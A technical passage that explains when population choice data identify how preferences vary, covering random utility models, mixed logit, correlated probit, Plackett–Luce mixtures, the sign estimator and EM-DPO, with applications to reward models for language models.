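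They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with the method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so ordinary Nash learning did worse for that group than random choice. The simulated tasters never made mistakes, a case in which D is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee. With noisier choices (β = 4), distortion was 1.09 with the method and 1.27 with ordinary Nash learning. The team chose the groups partly by judgement, after looking at a separate sample of the ratings.

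### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) keeps the single reward model but changes how developers fit it. The paper first shows a problem with the standard fit. Suppose utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, with taste weights w that differ between evaluators. If the feature differences between compared options follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the standard method recovers the direction of an unequally weighted average of w. Each evaluator counts in proportion to their average p(1 − p), where p is their probability of picking the first option. This product is 0.25 for someone undecided and about 0.01 for someone 99% sure, so people with strong preferences lose influence.

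Standard training minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the recorded choice. This makes the scores reproduce the win rates as closely as possible. The sign estimator uses classification loss, which counts how often the order of the scores contradicts the recorded choice. For any one pair, this loss is lowest when the scores follow the majority of choices, whether that majority is 51% or 99%. If one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, it minimises the loss regardless of how often each pair appears.

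That ranking matches average utility if tastes are symmetric in the sense of the previous section, meaning that for every pair of options, the deviation of L from its average has the same distribution as its negative. Aouad and colleagues state their assumption for each option separately, but their proof works only if it also holds for the differences between options. Suppose three equal groups deviate from the average by −1, 0 and +1 on option a, and by 0, +1 and −1 on option b. The deviations are symmetric for each option, but the differences (a minus b) are −1, −1 and +2, which are not symmetric. With β = 1, evaluators choose b 51.9% of the time even if a's average utility is 0.05 higher.

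A sufficient condition is that reversing everyone's departures from average utility, on all options at once, would leave the population's distribution of utilities unchanged. Normally distributed taste weights, a common assumption in economics, satisfy this condition. So does any population with two equally common types, including the one in the table of responses a, b and c. For that population, the sign estimator ranks b first, a second and c third, as average utility does, whatever c's share of the sample. The standard reward model ranks a and b in the wrong order once c's share exceeds 3.7%.

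None of this contradicts the impossibility result, which covers all populations. Its proofs rely on lopsided populations that symmetry excludes, such as a few people with strong preferences and many with weak ones. Even with symmetry, the sign estimator recovers only the order of average utilities. If utilities are linear and the compared options differ slightly in every combination of features, it also recovers the direction of the average taste weights, but never their overall size. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gets around the impossibility by collecting more data, recording how long each evaluator takes to choose.

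Comparisons can refute symmetry. If symmetry holds, the majorities follow average utility, so they can't form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. But the absence of a cycle doesn't confirm symmetry. The summary-length example has no cycle, yet the sign estimator also picks the medium summary. With only two options, the sign estimator always agrees with the standard method, so both would select the response from the previous section that one evaluator in ten finds offensive.

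Aouad and colleagues tested their estimator on 200 simulated people, each a language model prompted with a real person's answers to a long survey. The model gave each persona's probability of preferring one response to another for 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted taste weights to these probabilities, treated the weights as the truth and generated single choices from them. With 200,000 choices, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was 41° with their estimator, compared with 63° under the standard method. Disagreement with the population's true average preferences fell from 12% to 8%. The personas did not satisfy the symmetry condition, so the method can help even when its guarantee doesn't apply. But an error of 41° is still large, and language models imitating survey respondents may disagree less than people do, or in different ways.

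The change also makes the model harder to train. Classification loss stays flat until two scores swap places, so ordinary training has no slope to follow, and finding the exact minimum is intractable in general. The paper instead uses a smooth approximation and gradually sharpens it. Under symmetry and some further conditions, the estimation error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes about a thousand times as much data.

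A 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, where the method predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method and several others that explicitly model groups of users. These datasets contain people's choices but not their utilities, so better predictions don't show that its scores are closer to average utility.

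## Choice frequencies from many menus, and complete rankings

Comparing options two at a time can't reveal some facts about people's preferences, even when nobody makes mistakes. Suppose half of one population ranks three options a, b, c from best to worst, and the other half ranks them c, b, a. In a second population, half the people rank them b, c, a and the other half a, c, b. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, yet b is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of half the people in the second. Asking people to choose from all three options at once would reveal this difference.

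Random utility theory, which H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak set out in 1960, relates choices from different menus, where a menu is the set of options offered for one choice. In its general form, the theory imposes no formula on utilities. Each evaluator has a preference order, a strict ranking of all the options, and picks the highest-ranked option on the menu. The data are the shares of people who choose each option from each menu, and the unknowns are the shares of the population that hold each preference order. People can still answer anonymously and only once. The model also describes one person whose preference order changes at random between choices, and these data can't distinguish that from lasting differences between people.

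### Three options

With three options, the choice frequencies identify the share of every preference order. Suppose 60% of people choose b from {b, c} and 35% choose it from {a, b, c}. Everyone who prefers b to c chooses b from the smaller menu. Adding a draws away only those who like a even more than b, and they must rank the options a, b, c. Their share is therefore

P(a over b over c) = P(b chosen from {b, c}) − P(b chosen from {a, b, c}) = 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25.

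The other five orders follow in the same way. If a gets 40% and c gets 25% of the choices from the full menu, a and b split their pair equally, and a beats c 60% of the time, the whole population looks like this:

| Order | Frequency in the pair, minus frequency in the full menu | Share |
|---|---|---|
| abc | b: 0.60 − 0.35 | 0.25 |
| acb | c: 0.40 − 0.25 | 0.15 |
| bac | a: 0.60 − 0.40 | 0.20 |
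| bca | c: 0.40 − 0.25 | 0.15 |
| cab | a: 0.50 − 0.40 | 0.10 |
| cba | b: 0.50 − 0.35 | 0.15 |

A negative difference would show that no mix of preference orders fits the data, because adding an option can make people choose the existing ones less often but not more often. The psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that, for any number of options, a random utility model fits the data if and only if every share calculated this way is zero or more.

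The formula compares people who saw one menu with people who saw another, so both groups need the same mix of preferences. Random assignment ensures this in a large sample, but many companies tailor menus to their customers. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, imagines a food-delivery platform in a city where half the customers prefer an ordinary sushi restaurant and half prefer a pizzeria. The platform adds an expensive sushi restaurant, which nobody orders from, and shows it to 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers. The ordinary sushi restaurant then gets 90% of orders when the expensive one is on the menu and 10% when it isn't.

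The three-option formula would give 0.10 − 0.90, or −80%, as the share of people who rank expensive sushi first, ordinary sushi second and pizza last. Every customer here has a fixed ranking, but an analyst might conclude that the expensive restaurant acts as a decoy and makes the ordinary one look like good value. Wang proves that tailored menus could produce any choice frequencies.

Knowing how many people saw each menu recovers some of the lost information. Across both menus, half of all customers chose ordinary sushi and half chose pizza, so half prefer the sushi to the pizza. If everyone saw the longer menu, between 45% and 50% would choose ordinary sushi. The exact share is unknown because the 5% of customers who chose it from the shorter menu might have preferred the expensive restaurant.

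### Four options

Four options can be ranked in 24 orders. The shares of the population holding each order must sum to 100%, so there are 23 independent unknowns. The menus provide only 17 independent frequencies: one from each of the six pairs, two from each of the four menus of three, and three from the full menu. The data therefore can't identify every population.

The standard example is from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn in 1998. Here, abcd means the order that puts a first and d last. One population is half abcd and half badc, and the other is half abdc and half bacd.

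| Menu | Half abcd, half badc | Half abdc, half bacd |
|---|---|---|
| Any menu with both a and b | a 50%, b 50% | a 50%, b 50% |
| Any menu with one of a and b, and at least one of c and d | a or b, whichever is available, 100% | a or b, whichever is available, 100% |
| {c, d} | c 50%, d 50% | c 50%, d 50% |

These rows cover all 11 menus of two or more options. Everyone who puts a first prefers c to d in one population and d to c in the other. The two populations have no preference order in common, so the data don't even identify which orders people hold.

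What the data do identify, by Falmagne's result, is the share of people who rank exactly a given set of options above a given option. For instance, the share who rank a and c, but not d, above b is

P(b from {b, d}) − P(b from {a, b, d}) − P(b from {b, c, d}) + P(b from {a, b, c, d}).

With three options, if only a ranks above b, the order must be abc. With four, if exactly a and b rank above c, the order could be abcd or bacd. These shares still determine how often each option comes first, second, third or last. Any voting rule that awards points by position, such as the Borda count, therefore gives the same result in both of Fishburn's populations.

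The missing information matters when a decision involves more than one comparison. If someone chooses a over b, a personalised assistant should offer them c in the abcd–badc population but d in the abdc–bacd population. It also matters for collective decisions. Suppose a town must adopt either a or b, and either c or d, and nobody's view on one question depends on the answer to the other. Adopting a and c gives half of the abcd–badc population both things they wanted and the other half neither, while everyone in the abdc–bacd population gets exactly one.

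Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, calculate how much such data leave undetermined. In their example, voters rank four transport policies: high-speed rail (a), buses and subways (b), congestion charges (c) and bike lanes (d). A quarter of voters rank them abcd, a quarter badc, three eighths abdc and one eighth bacd. The abdc voters are suburban commuters, and an analyst wants to know how many there are.

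Moving equal numbers of voters from the orders abdc and bacd to abcd and badc leaves every choice frequency unchanged. Doing this until nobody holds bacd lowers the share of suburban commuters to 3/8 − 1/8 = 1/4. Moving voters in the opposite direction until nobody holds abcd or badc raises it to 3/8 + 1/4 = 5/8. So even polls on every possible menu, with unlimited respondents, would only show that the share is between 25% and 62.5%.

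Caradonna and Turansick prove that a chain of exchanges like this one links any two populations with identical choice frequencies, however many options there are, so these exchanges account for all the ambiguity. Each exchange takes two preference orders with the same options in their top k places and swaps their rankings of the remaining options. An analyst can then use linear programming to find the highest and lowest possible share of any group. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011) had also used linear programming to bound such shares in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings over Discrete Choices*.

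### What complete rankings add

If every evaluator ranks all the options, the share of each preference order is the share of people who submit it. In Fishburn's example, two choices from each person are enough. The analyst asks everyone to choose between a and b and then between c and d, keeps each person's answers together, and checks whether the people who chose a also chose c.

Two linked choices are also enough for the general case with four options, if everyone first chooses from the full menu. Among the people who choose a, only the order of b, c and d is still unknown. The analyst can show each of them a random menu drawn from those three options and apply the three-option formula within the group. With five options, people would also have to name their second favourite before seeing the random menu, and each further option adds one more question. This assumes that each person's preference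 order stays the same between questions.

Even complete rankings contain no information about strength of preference. An evaluator who ranks a first, b second and c third may have utilities of 10, 9 and 0, or of 10, 1 and 0. If 60% of people rank a above b and the rest rank b above a, a has the higher average utility when everyone's preferences are equally strong, but b does when the minority's are twice as strong.

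With a Bradley–Terry evaluator, the frequency of mistakes reveals the relative size of the utility gaps. Here nobody makes mistakes, and the theory makes no assumption about how utilities vary across people, so choice frequencies give no information about the size of the gaps. The logit and probit models in the next section do make such an assumption.

### Restrictions on preference orders

An analyst who has only unlinked choices can sometimes get a unique answer by ruling out some preference orders in advance. Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu (2017), in *Single-Crossing Random Utility Models*, assume that the options lie on a known scale, such as spending plans from the most expensive to the cheapest. They also assume that evaluators can be lined up so that, for any two plans, once someone prefers the more expensive one, everyone further along does too. At most one population of this kind fits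 any set of choice frequencies.

In Fishburn's example, if the scale runs a, b, c, d from highest to lowest, the assumption selects the population of abcd and badc. The badc people come first in the line and prefer the lower option in both {a, b} and {c, d}, while the abcd people prefer the higher option in both. The orders abdc and bacd can't form such a line, because whichever comes first, one of the two preferences switches from the higher option to the lower. But Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, points out that if the scale runs a, b, d, c instead, the assumption selects abdc and bacd.

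The inferred group shares can therefore depend heavily on the choice of scale. With the scale a, b, c, d, the transport poll has a single-crossing solution in which suburban commuters make up 25% of voters. Swapping bike lanes and congestion charges on the scale raises the suburban commuters' share to 62.5%. These are the lowest and highest shares consistent with the data, and we cannot choose between them from the poll alone. Single-crossing is more plausible when the options have an obvious order, as tax rates do, than for four transport policies.

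Some choice frequencies fit no single-crossing population, so data can refute the single-crossing assumption. Caradonna and Turansick propose a more general condition that selects exactly one population for any data that fit a random utility model, and this is the single-crossing population whenever one exists. No such data can therefore count against the condition. It is a convenient rule for choosing among equivalent populations, but treating the chosen population as the real one requires outside justification.

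More generally, suppose the analyst lists the permitted preference orders before seeing the data. Chambers and Turansick (2025), in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, prove that a list for n options can guarantee that choice frequencies determine a unique distribution over its orders only if it contains at most (n − 2)2^(n−1) + 2 orders. A single-crossing list is much shorter, with at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 orders.

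| Options | Possible orders | Longest list with a unique answer | Longest single-crossing list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 50 | 11 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 | 37 |

With nine options, the analyst has to rule out more than 99.5% of all possible orders.

Turansick takes a different approach and asks when the data happen to have only one explanation, without any restriction. Once an analyst has found one population that fits, it is the only one unless it contains two preference orders that

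- have the same set of options in their top k places, for some k;
- rank those options differently; and
- also rank the remaining options differently.

Fishburn's orders abcd and badc meet all three conditions with k = 2. A population with 50% abcd, 30% abdc and 20% dcba contains no such pair, so the choice frequencies identify it exactly. The orders abcd and abdc both rank a above b, and dcba never has the same top group as either of them.

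To tell whether only one distribution of preference orders fits the data, it is enough to check every set of four options, because any ambiguity in a larger set also appears in some group of four. But if at least a few people hold each possible order, more than one distribution always fits when there are four or more options. The logit model implies such a population, so data that fit a logit perfectly also fit other distributions. A single distribution is therefore most likely to be identified when people's preferences fall into a few distinct patterns.

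### Choices between lotteries

Another way to restrict preferences is to offer people lotteries, which give each of several prizes with a stated probability. People who maximise expected utility value a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. *Random Expected Utility* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006) shows that if everyone does this, choice frequencies identify the distribution of utility functions in the population. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) gives a short proof for money prizes.

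Let the prizes be x₀ < x₁ < … < x_N, and suppose everyone prefers more money to less. The zero point and scale are again arbitrary, so we can set the utility of x₀ to 0 and that of x_N to 1 for each person. The N − 1 utilities in between, u₁ to u_(N−1), then completely describe that person's preferences.

1. Take a lottery p in which every prize has some chance. Make a second lottery by changing the probabilities of x₁, …, x_N by small amounts εr₁, …, εr_N and adjusting the probability of x₀ so that the total stays at 100%.
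2. The change in expected utility is ε(u₁r₁ + … + u_N r_N), so an evaluator prefers p if the sum in brackets is negative.
3. Set r_N = −t. Since u_N = 1, an evaluator prefers p exactly when u₁r₁ + … + u_(N−1)r_(N−1) < t.
4. The share of people who choose p is therefore the share for whom this weighted sum is below t. Varying t gives the whole distribution of the sum, and varying the r's gives the distribution of every such sum.
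5. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of all weighted sums of several quantities determine their joint distribution. The choice frequencies thus identify how u₁, …, u_(N−1) vary together across the population.

For example, let the prizes be $0, $30, $60 and $100. In one population, half the people have utilities of 0.2 for $30 and 0.5 for $60, and the other half have 0.4 and 0.8. In a second population, half have 0.2 and 0.8, and the other half have 0.4 and 0.5. Questions that involve only one of $30 and $60 can't distinguish the two populations, because each prize has the same distribution of utilities in both.

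Suppose people now choose between a lottery with a 25% chance of each prize and one with chances of 19%, 30%, 30% and 21% of winning $0, $30, $60 and $100. The second lottery's expected utility is higher by 0.05(u₁ + u₂) − 0.04, so people prefer the first only if their utilities for $30 and $60 add up to less than 0.8. Half the people in the first population choose the first lottery, and nobody in the second population does. A single choice between lotteries can depend on a person's utilities for $30 and $60 together, whereas no menu in Fishburn's example shows how one person chooses from both {a, b} and {c, d}.

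The proof uses only single, anonymous choices between two lotteries. It doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility results, because in those results evaluators could make mistakes or compared options without known probabilities. If evaluators sometimes pick the lottery they like less, the share who choose p no longer equals the share who prefer it.

The result gives some information about strength of preference, such as how many people would gain more than half as much from $60 as from $100. It doesn't show whether one person cares more about $100 than another does, because the scale from 0 to 1 is set separately for each person by convention.

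The assumption of expected utility also has testable implications. For instance, Gul and Pesendorfer show that nobody should choose a lottery that is a mixture of others on the menu. But passing such tests doesn't confirm that anyone maximises expected utility. In *Random Non-Expected Utility*, Lin (2020) constructs a population in which no one does, although its choice frequencies fit the theory perfectly.

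Real people often depart from expected utility. In the Allais paradox, many people's preference between two lotteries reverses when an experimenter changes a part that both lotteries share. Lin therefore examines whether the uniqueness result survives in models that allow this. It does under disappointment aversion, which adds one number per person for how heavily they weigh outcomes worse than the lottery's overall value. It survives only partly under weighted expected utility, where each prize has a weight g as well as a utility, and a lottery with prize probabilities p is worth

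Σ g u p / Σ g p.

If everyone prefers more money to less, the choice frequencies identify the population when there are three prizes, but not when there are four or more.

The reason is similar to the one in Fishburn's example. Choices near a given lottery identify how the population's trade-offs between prizes are distributed at that lottery. Under expected utility, each person makes the same trade-offs everywhere, so one lottery is enough. Under weighted expected utility, a person's trade-offs vary from lottery to lottery, and the choice frequencies don't directly show how to match trade-offs at one lottery with the same person's trade-offs at another.

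With three prizes, two numbers describe each person's trade-offs. Lotteries between the best and worst prizes reveal the distribution of every weighted average of these two numbers, which determines how the numbers vary together. With four prizes, it takes four numbers to describe each person's trade-offs, and lotteries reveal the distributions of only some combinations of them. Lin uses this to construct two different populations with identical choice frequencies in every menu.

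Linking each person's choices across questions can restore uniqueness here too. Lin's 2020 paper shows that, with three prizes, joint answers to three pairwise questions identify the distribution of weighted-utility preferences, even without assuming that everyone prefers more money to less.

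## Choosing among three options, and small numbers of evaluator types

With four or more options, knowing how often people choose each option from every menu isn't always enough to identify what share of people have each preference order, unless the analyst assumes something about how utilities vary between people. Most applied researchers make such an assumption, for example a formula for utility, a normal distribution or a small number of evaluator types. Under several of these assumptions, having each person choose once among three options identifies how tastes vary, whereas having each person choose once between two options does not, however many people answer.

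### The random-coefficients logit

A random-coefficients logit, also known as a mixed logit, gives each evaluator i their own taste weights w_i over an option's known features x_a, so that u_i(a) = w_i · x_a. An evaluator with weights w picks a from a menu with probability

e^(w·x_a) / Σ_b e^(w·x_b),

where the sum runs over all options on the menu. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, so any real differences in precision end up in w. The analyst wants to know f(w), the distribution of weights across the population.

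Suppose a restaurant serves a curry in mild, medium and hot versions, with a single feature equal to −1, 0 and 1. Half the customers have w = 2 and the other half have w = −2. If each customer chooses between two versions, every pair splits 50–50, as it would if nobody cared about spice. If each customer chooses from all three, the populations look different:

| Population | Any pair | Mild | Medium | Hot |
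|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half w = 2, half w = −2 | 50–50 | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Everyone w = 0 | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Few people with strong tastes in either direction choose medium, so its low share shows that customers disagree.

Pairs fail here because of a symmetry in the choice curve. Let g(z) = σ(z) − 1/2. This is an odd function, meaning that g(−z) = −g(z), so a person with weights w raises an option's win rate by exactly as much as a person with weights −w lowers it. If the features of a and b differ by d = x_a − x_b, the win rate of a is

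1/2 + ∫ g(w·d) f(w) dw = 1/2 + ½ ∫ g(w·d) [f(w) − f(−w)] dw.

The data therefore depend on f only through the difference f(w) − f(−w). Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use the even split between w and −w to prove that single pairwise choices don't identify f.

Uneven splits can also produce the same win rates as a different population. If 60% of people have weights w and 40% have −w, every win rate is the same as in a population where 20% have weights w and the other 80% are indifferent. This happens because the 40% with −w offset an equal share of the people with w, so together they affect win rates exactly as the indifferent 80% do.

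Pairwise choices identify the part of the taste distribution that doesn't cancel, if the options' features vary enough and extreme tastes are rare. If no taste occurs alongside its exact opposite, nothing cancels and pairwise choices identify the whole distribution. This happens, for example, when everyone prefers a lower price, however much they disagree about everything else. But if tastes spread continuously in all directions, as in a normal distribution, almost every taste has an opposite in the population.

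The average of w can also be identified. When two options differ only slightly, the choice curve is nearly straight, and the win rate is close to 1/2 + E[w]·d/4. An analyst who trusts the formula can use such pairs to find the average taste weights, and from them the average utility of any option. The earlier impossibility results don't rule this out, because they allow each option to have any utilities. Here, the analyst can use the formula to extend what choices between nearly identical options reveal to very different ones.

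### Why a third option helps

Suppose options b and c have identical features and a differs from them by d. A person with weights w then picks a with probability e^z/(e^z + 2), where z = w·d. This is the same S-shaped curve as before, but shifted sideways by log 2, so opposite tastes no longer cancel. For small d, the share of people who pick a is

1/3 + (2/9)E[z] + (1/27)E[z²] − (1/81)E[z³] + …

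The averages E[z], E[z²], E[z³] and so on are the moments of z. No coefficient in this series is zero, so an analyst who knows exactly how the share changes as d moves away from zero can work out every moment. With two options, the series is 1/2 + E[z]/4 − E[z³]/48 + …, which has no even powers and so leaves out E[z²], the moment that measures how widely tastes are spread.

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that choices of this kind determine the entire distribution of w. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem, it has four conditions:

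- Each menu has at least three options.
- The options' features vary continuously in every direction around a point where all the options are alike. Small variations are enough, whereas related results needed a feature that varies over a very wide range.
- People's tastes are independent of the options they see.
- The moments of w are finite and don't grow too fast. The exact requirement, Carleman's condition, is that the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over l = 1, 2, 3, … is infinite, where m_l is the average of the l-th power of the length of w.

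The last condition is there because two different distributions can have all the same moments if extreme values are common enough. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy the condition. The lognormal distribution, which economists often use to model sensitivity to price, does not, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

For chatbot feedback, the third condition is doubtful when people write their own prompts, as on LM Arena, because what they ask about probably reflects what they value. The model also requires a known list of features, such as relevance, informativeness and style, and a utility linear in those features. Chidambaram and colleagues describe extending it to other reward models as an open question. In economics, *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (2020) shows that choices identify the moments of taste weights in a wider class of models, including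 some where people buy bundles of goods or overlook some alternatives.

Even when the theorem holds, estimating f can take a great deal of data. According to *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2020), identification is "irregular" for quantities such as the share of people whose weight lies below a given value. This means that the estimation error can't shrink at the usual rate, at which four times as much data halves it. An analyst may therefore need far more answers to estimate how many people dislike spicy food than to estimate the average taste for it.

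### Correlated utilities

The correlated probit model draws each evaluator's utilities for the n options from a joint normal distribution, and does not need a list of features. The evaluator picks the option with the highest utility. The unknowns are the means, variances and correlations of these utilities. If the utilities of two options are highly correlated, evaluators who like one more than average tend to like the other more than average too.

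*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that pairwise choices can't identify this model when there are three or more options. In the simplest case, all the average utilities are equal. The difference between any two utilities is then normally distributed around zero, so every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are.

For example, suppose a film, its sequel and an unrelated film all have the same average utility and variance. The utilities of the film and its sequel have a correlation of 0.9, and neither is correlated with the utility of the unrelated film. If people choose from all three, the unrelated film gets 45% of the choices and the other two get 27.5% each, because they compete for the same fans. Without any correlation, each film would get a third.

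Win rates don't identify the averages, even when the averages are unequal. There are n(n − 1)/2 win rates for n options, but the model has n − 2 more unknowns than win rates, even after the analyst fixes the zero point and the scale. The analyst can therefore change the averages slightly and still reproduce every win rate by adjusting the variances and correlations.

Choices from every pair and every set of three are enough. By the three-option formula in the previous section, they give the frequency of each ranking of any three options. For options a, b and c, the proof then works as follows:

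1. The win rate of a over b gives the average difference between their utilities, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The same applies to the other two pairs.
2. Once these are known, the frequency of the ranking c, b, a depends only on the correlation between two differences, a minus b and b minus c. It rises with that correlation, so the analyst can work backwards to find it.
3. The two differences add up to a minus c. The standard deviations of the three differences therefore behave like the sides of a triangle, and their correlations determine its angles. Knowing the angles gives the ratios of the sides.

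With more than three options, sets of three that have two options in common link the results, until only one overall scale remains arbitrary.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' result also covers average utilities, which single pairwise choices could not identify, but it depends on utilities being jointly normal. Doubling all the utilities of everyone whose favourite is option a would increase a's average advantage without changing any choices. Only the normality assumption rules out this alternative population.

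The paper also shows that estimating every average and covariance to within ε takes a number of three-option rankings that grows roughly in proportion to n²/ε², and that its algorithm achieves this rate. The lower bound implies, for example, that with 100 options and an average variance of 1, estimating every covariance to within 0.0125 with 95% reliability takes almost 500,000 rankings.

The upper bound on the sample size also contains the factor γ^(−24), where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options. Halving γ multiplies the bound by almost 17 million. The algorithm may need far fewer samples in practice, but the guarantee is of little use when some rankings are rare.

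The researchers tested the model by using a person's ranking of four items to predict that person's choice between two others. In simulated data with equal averages and strong correlations, a probit model fitted to best-of-three choices predicted the choice correctly 79% of the time. A probit model fitted to pairs and a plain logit model, which ignores correlations, were each correct only 50% of the time.

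The gains on real data were much smaller. The researchers used rankings of sushi and ratings of jokes and films, and tested 16 combinations of dataset and model features. The best-of-three probit was 1 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the pairwise probit in all 16. But it was 2 points more accurate than the plain logit in one case, 1 point less accurate in another and equally accurate in the other 14. The pairwise probit was less accurate than the logit in all 16, and in simulations it also produced estimates of correlations that didn't exist.

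Average popularity explains much of what people choose in these datasets, so correlations add little. They matter more when choosing a menu. The logit's best two-item sushi menu was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to similar people. The best-of-three probit's menu was ordinary tuna and sea urchin. Sea urchin divides opinion, but the people who like it tend to be less keen on tuna. The probit's menus of two or three items included the favourite sushi of more people in the test group than the logit's did.

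### A few evaluator types

Analysts often assume that the population consists of a few evaluator types, each with its own utilities. The unknowns are then each type's utilities and share of the population. The order of the types is arbitrary, so identification here means identification up to relabelling.

For rankings, the usual building block is the Plackett–Luce model. The evaluator picks a favourite from all the options with logit probabilities, then picks a second from those that remain, and so on. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that a mixture of k such types is not identified if people rank 2k − 1 options or fewer, even with unlimited complete rankings. For two types, this means that three options are too few. Their construction gives examples like this one, in which everyone values b and c equally:

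| Population | Share of people | Probability of ranking a first |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 40% |
| One | 30% | 80% |
| Two | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 80% | 60% |

In both populations, a comes first in 52% of rankings, second in 29.3% and third in 18.7%, and the order of b and c is random. Everyone in population one values a more than b and c, since each person ranks it first more than a third of the time. In population two, a fifth of people value a less than b and c, but we can't tell from complete rankings whether this minority exists.

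Counting the unknowns helps explain the limit of 2k − 1. When all options except a are tied, the rankings of m options give only the frequency with which a comes in each of the m places, and m − 1 of these frequencies are independent. The k types have k probabilities of ranking a first and k − 1 independent shares, which makes 2k − 1 unknowns. There are therefore fewer independent frequencies than unknowns whenever m is 2k − 1 or less.

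With four or more options, complete rankings always identify two types. For more than two types, Zhao and colleagues prove generic identification, which allows exceptions of measure zero. It holds for m ≥ 6 options and up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! types, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ! is the factorial.

| Options ranked | Exceptions definitely exist with | Proof of generic identification covers |
|---|---|---|
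| 6 | 4 or more types | up to 2 types |
| 8 | 5 or more types | up to 6 types |
| 10 | 6 or more types | up to 24 types |

With ten options and 15 evaluator types, some populations produce the same data as a different population, but a population drawn at random almost surely does not.

In 2008, Isobel Claire Gormley and Thomas Brendan Murphy fitted a mixture of four types to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted the types as voting blocs. Zhao and colleagues point out that their negative result applies to four types whenever there are fewer than eight options, and that their generic result doesn't cover four types with five options. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the votes equally well, although nobody has shown that one does.

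### Two types from pairs alone

A complete ranking links several choices by the same person, but pairwise choices can be enough to identify evaluator types even without such links. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that if the population consists of two Bradley–Terry types and there are at least five options, the win rates of all pairs generically identify both types' utilities and population shares.

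At least five options are needed. With four, there are six win rates but seven unknowns (three utilities for each type, after fixing the zero points, and one type's share of the evaluators). With five, there are ten win rates and nine unknowns.

Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution, so the researchers rewrote them as polynomials and used a result from algebraic geometry. By this result, if such a system has at least two solutions for almost all parameter values, and exactly two at one suitable test point, then it has exactly two almost everywhere. There are always at least two solutions, because swapping the labels of the types in one solution gives another. The researchers used algebra software to check a single test case and found no others. Each further option adds equations that are linear in its two unknown utilities, so the proof extends to any larger number of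 options.

This result is consistent with the failure of pairs in the random-coefficients logit, because that failure relies on one of the exceptions. If half the population has utilities u and the other half −u, every pair splits 50–50, however many options there are. With five options, this requires all four of the second type's free utilities to be the exact negatives of the first type's, and a small change to any of them moves some pairs away from 50–50.

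The result also depends on there being only two types. With five options, a third type would raise the number of unknowns to 14, while the number of win rates would still be ten. If tastes vary continuously, opposite tastes occur throughout the population rather than only by coincidence. Zhang and colleagues leave three or more types for future work. In their 2026 survey of the Bradley–Terry model, Fang and colleagues say that many questions about such mixtures are still open.

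Generic identification may also help little in practice near an exception. Suppose half the curry restaurant's customers have w = 2 and the other half have w = −1.9, and the chef can adjust the spice to any level. The two types are no longer exact opposites, but no curry beats another more than 50.6% of the time. Even with the best pair of curries, it would take roughly 30,000 choices to tell the result from a coin toss, and many more to work out each type's preferences.

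Choices from three options make it easier to identify evaluator types. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) notes that choices from pairs and sets of three identify two equally common types, even if there are only three options in total. When the types have known but unequal shares, the paper finds that identification fails only in rare cases and describes those cases exactly.

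### EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues propose a way to train a separate language model for each evaluator type without knowing who belongs to which. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, combines direct preference optimization with expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting mixtures. The analyst chooses the number of types, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Make one copy of the language model for each type and give all types equal shares. Identical copies would never grow apart, so the researchers start by grouping evaluators according to the text they preferred.
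2. For each evaluator, use the DPO formula for rewards to calculate how probable their recorded choices are under each type's model. Multiply each result by the type's share and rescale so that the evaluator's membership probabilities add up to one.
3. Set each type's share to the average membership probability across evaluators.
4. Retrain each copy on everyone's choices, weighting each evaluator by their probability of belonging to that type.
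5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. The researchers did this five times.

Suppose two types are equally common, and an evaluator makes a choice that has probability 0.8 under the first type's model and 0.4 under the second's. That evaluator belongs to the first type with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds, so the choice counts twice as much in training the first model as in training the second.

To compare choices from pairs with choices from sets of three, the researchers simulated users who each had one of three personalities. They used 990 short phrases, each with a score of −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). A personality consists of five weights, one for each trait, and its reward for a phrase is the weight on the relevant trait times the phrase's score. The first personality has weights (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5),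 the second has the negatives of those weights, and the third has (0, 2, 0, 2, 0). They make up 30%, 30% and 40% of users, respectively.

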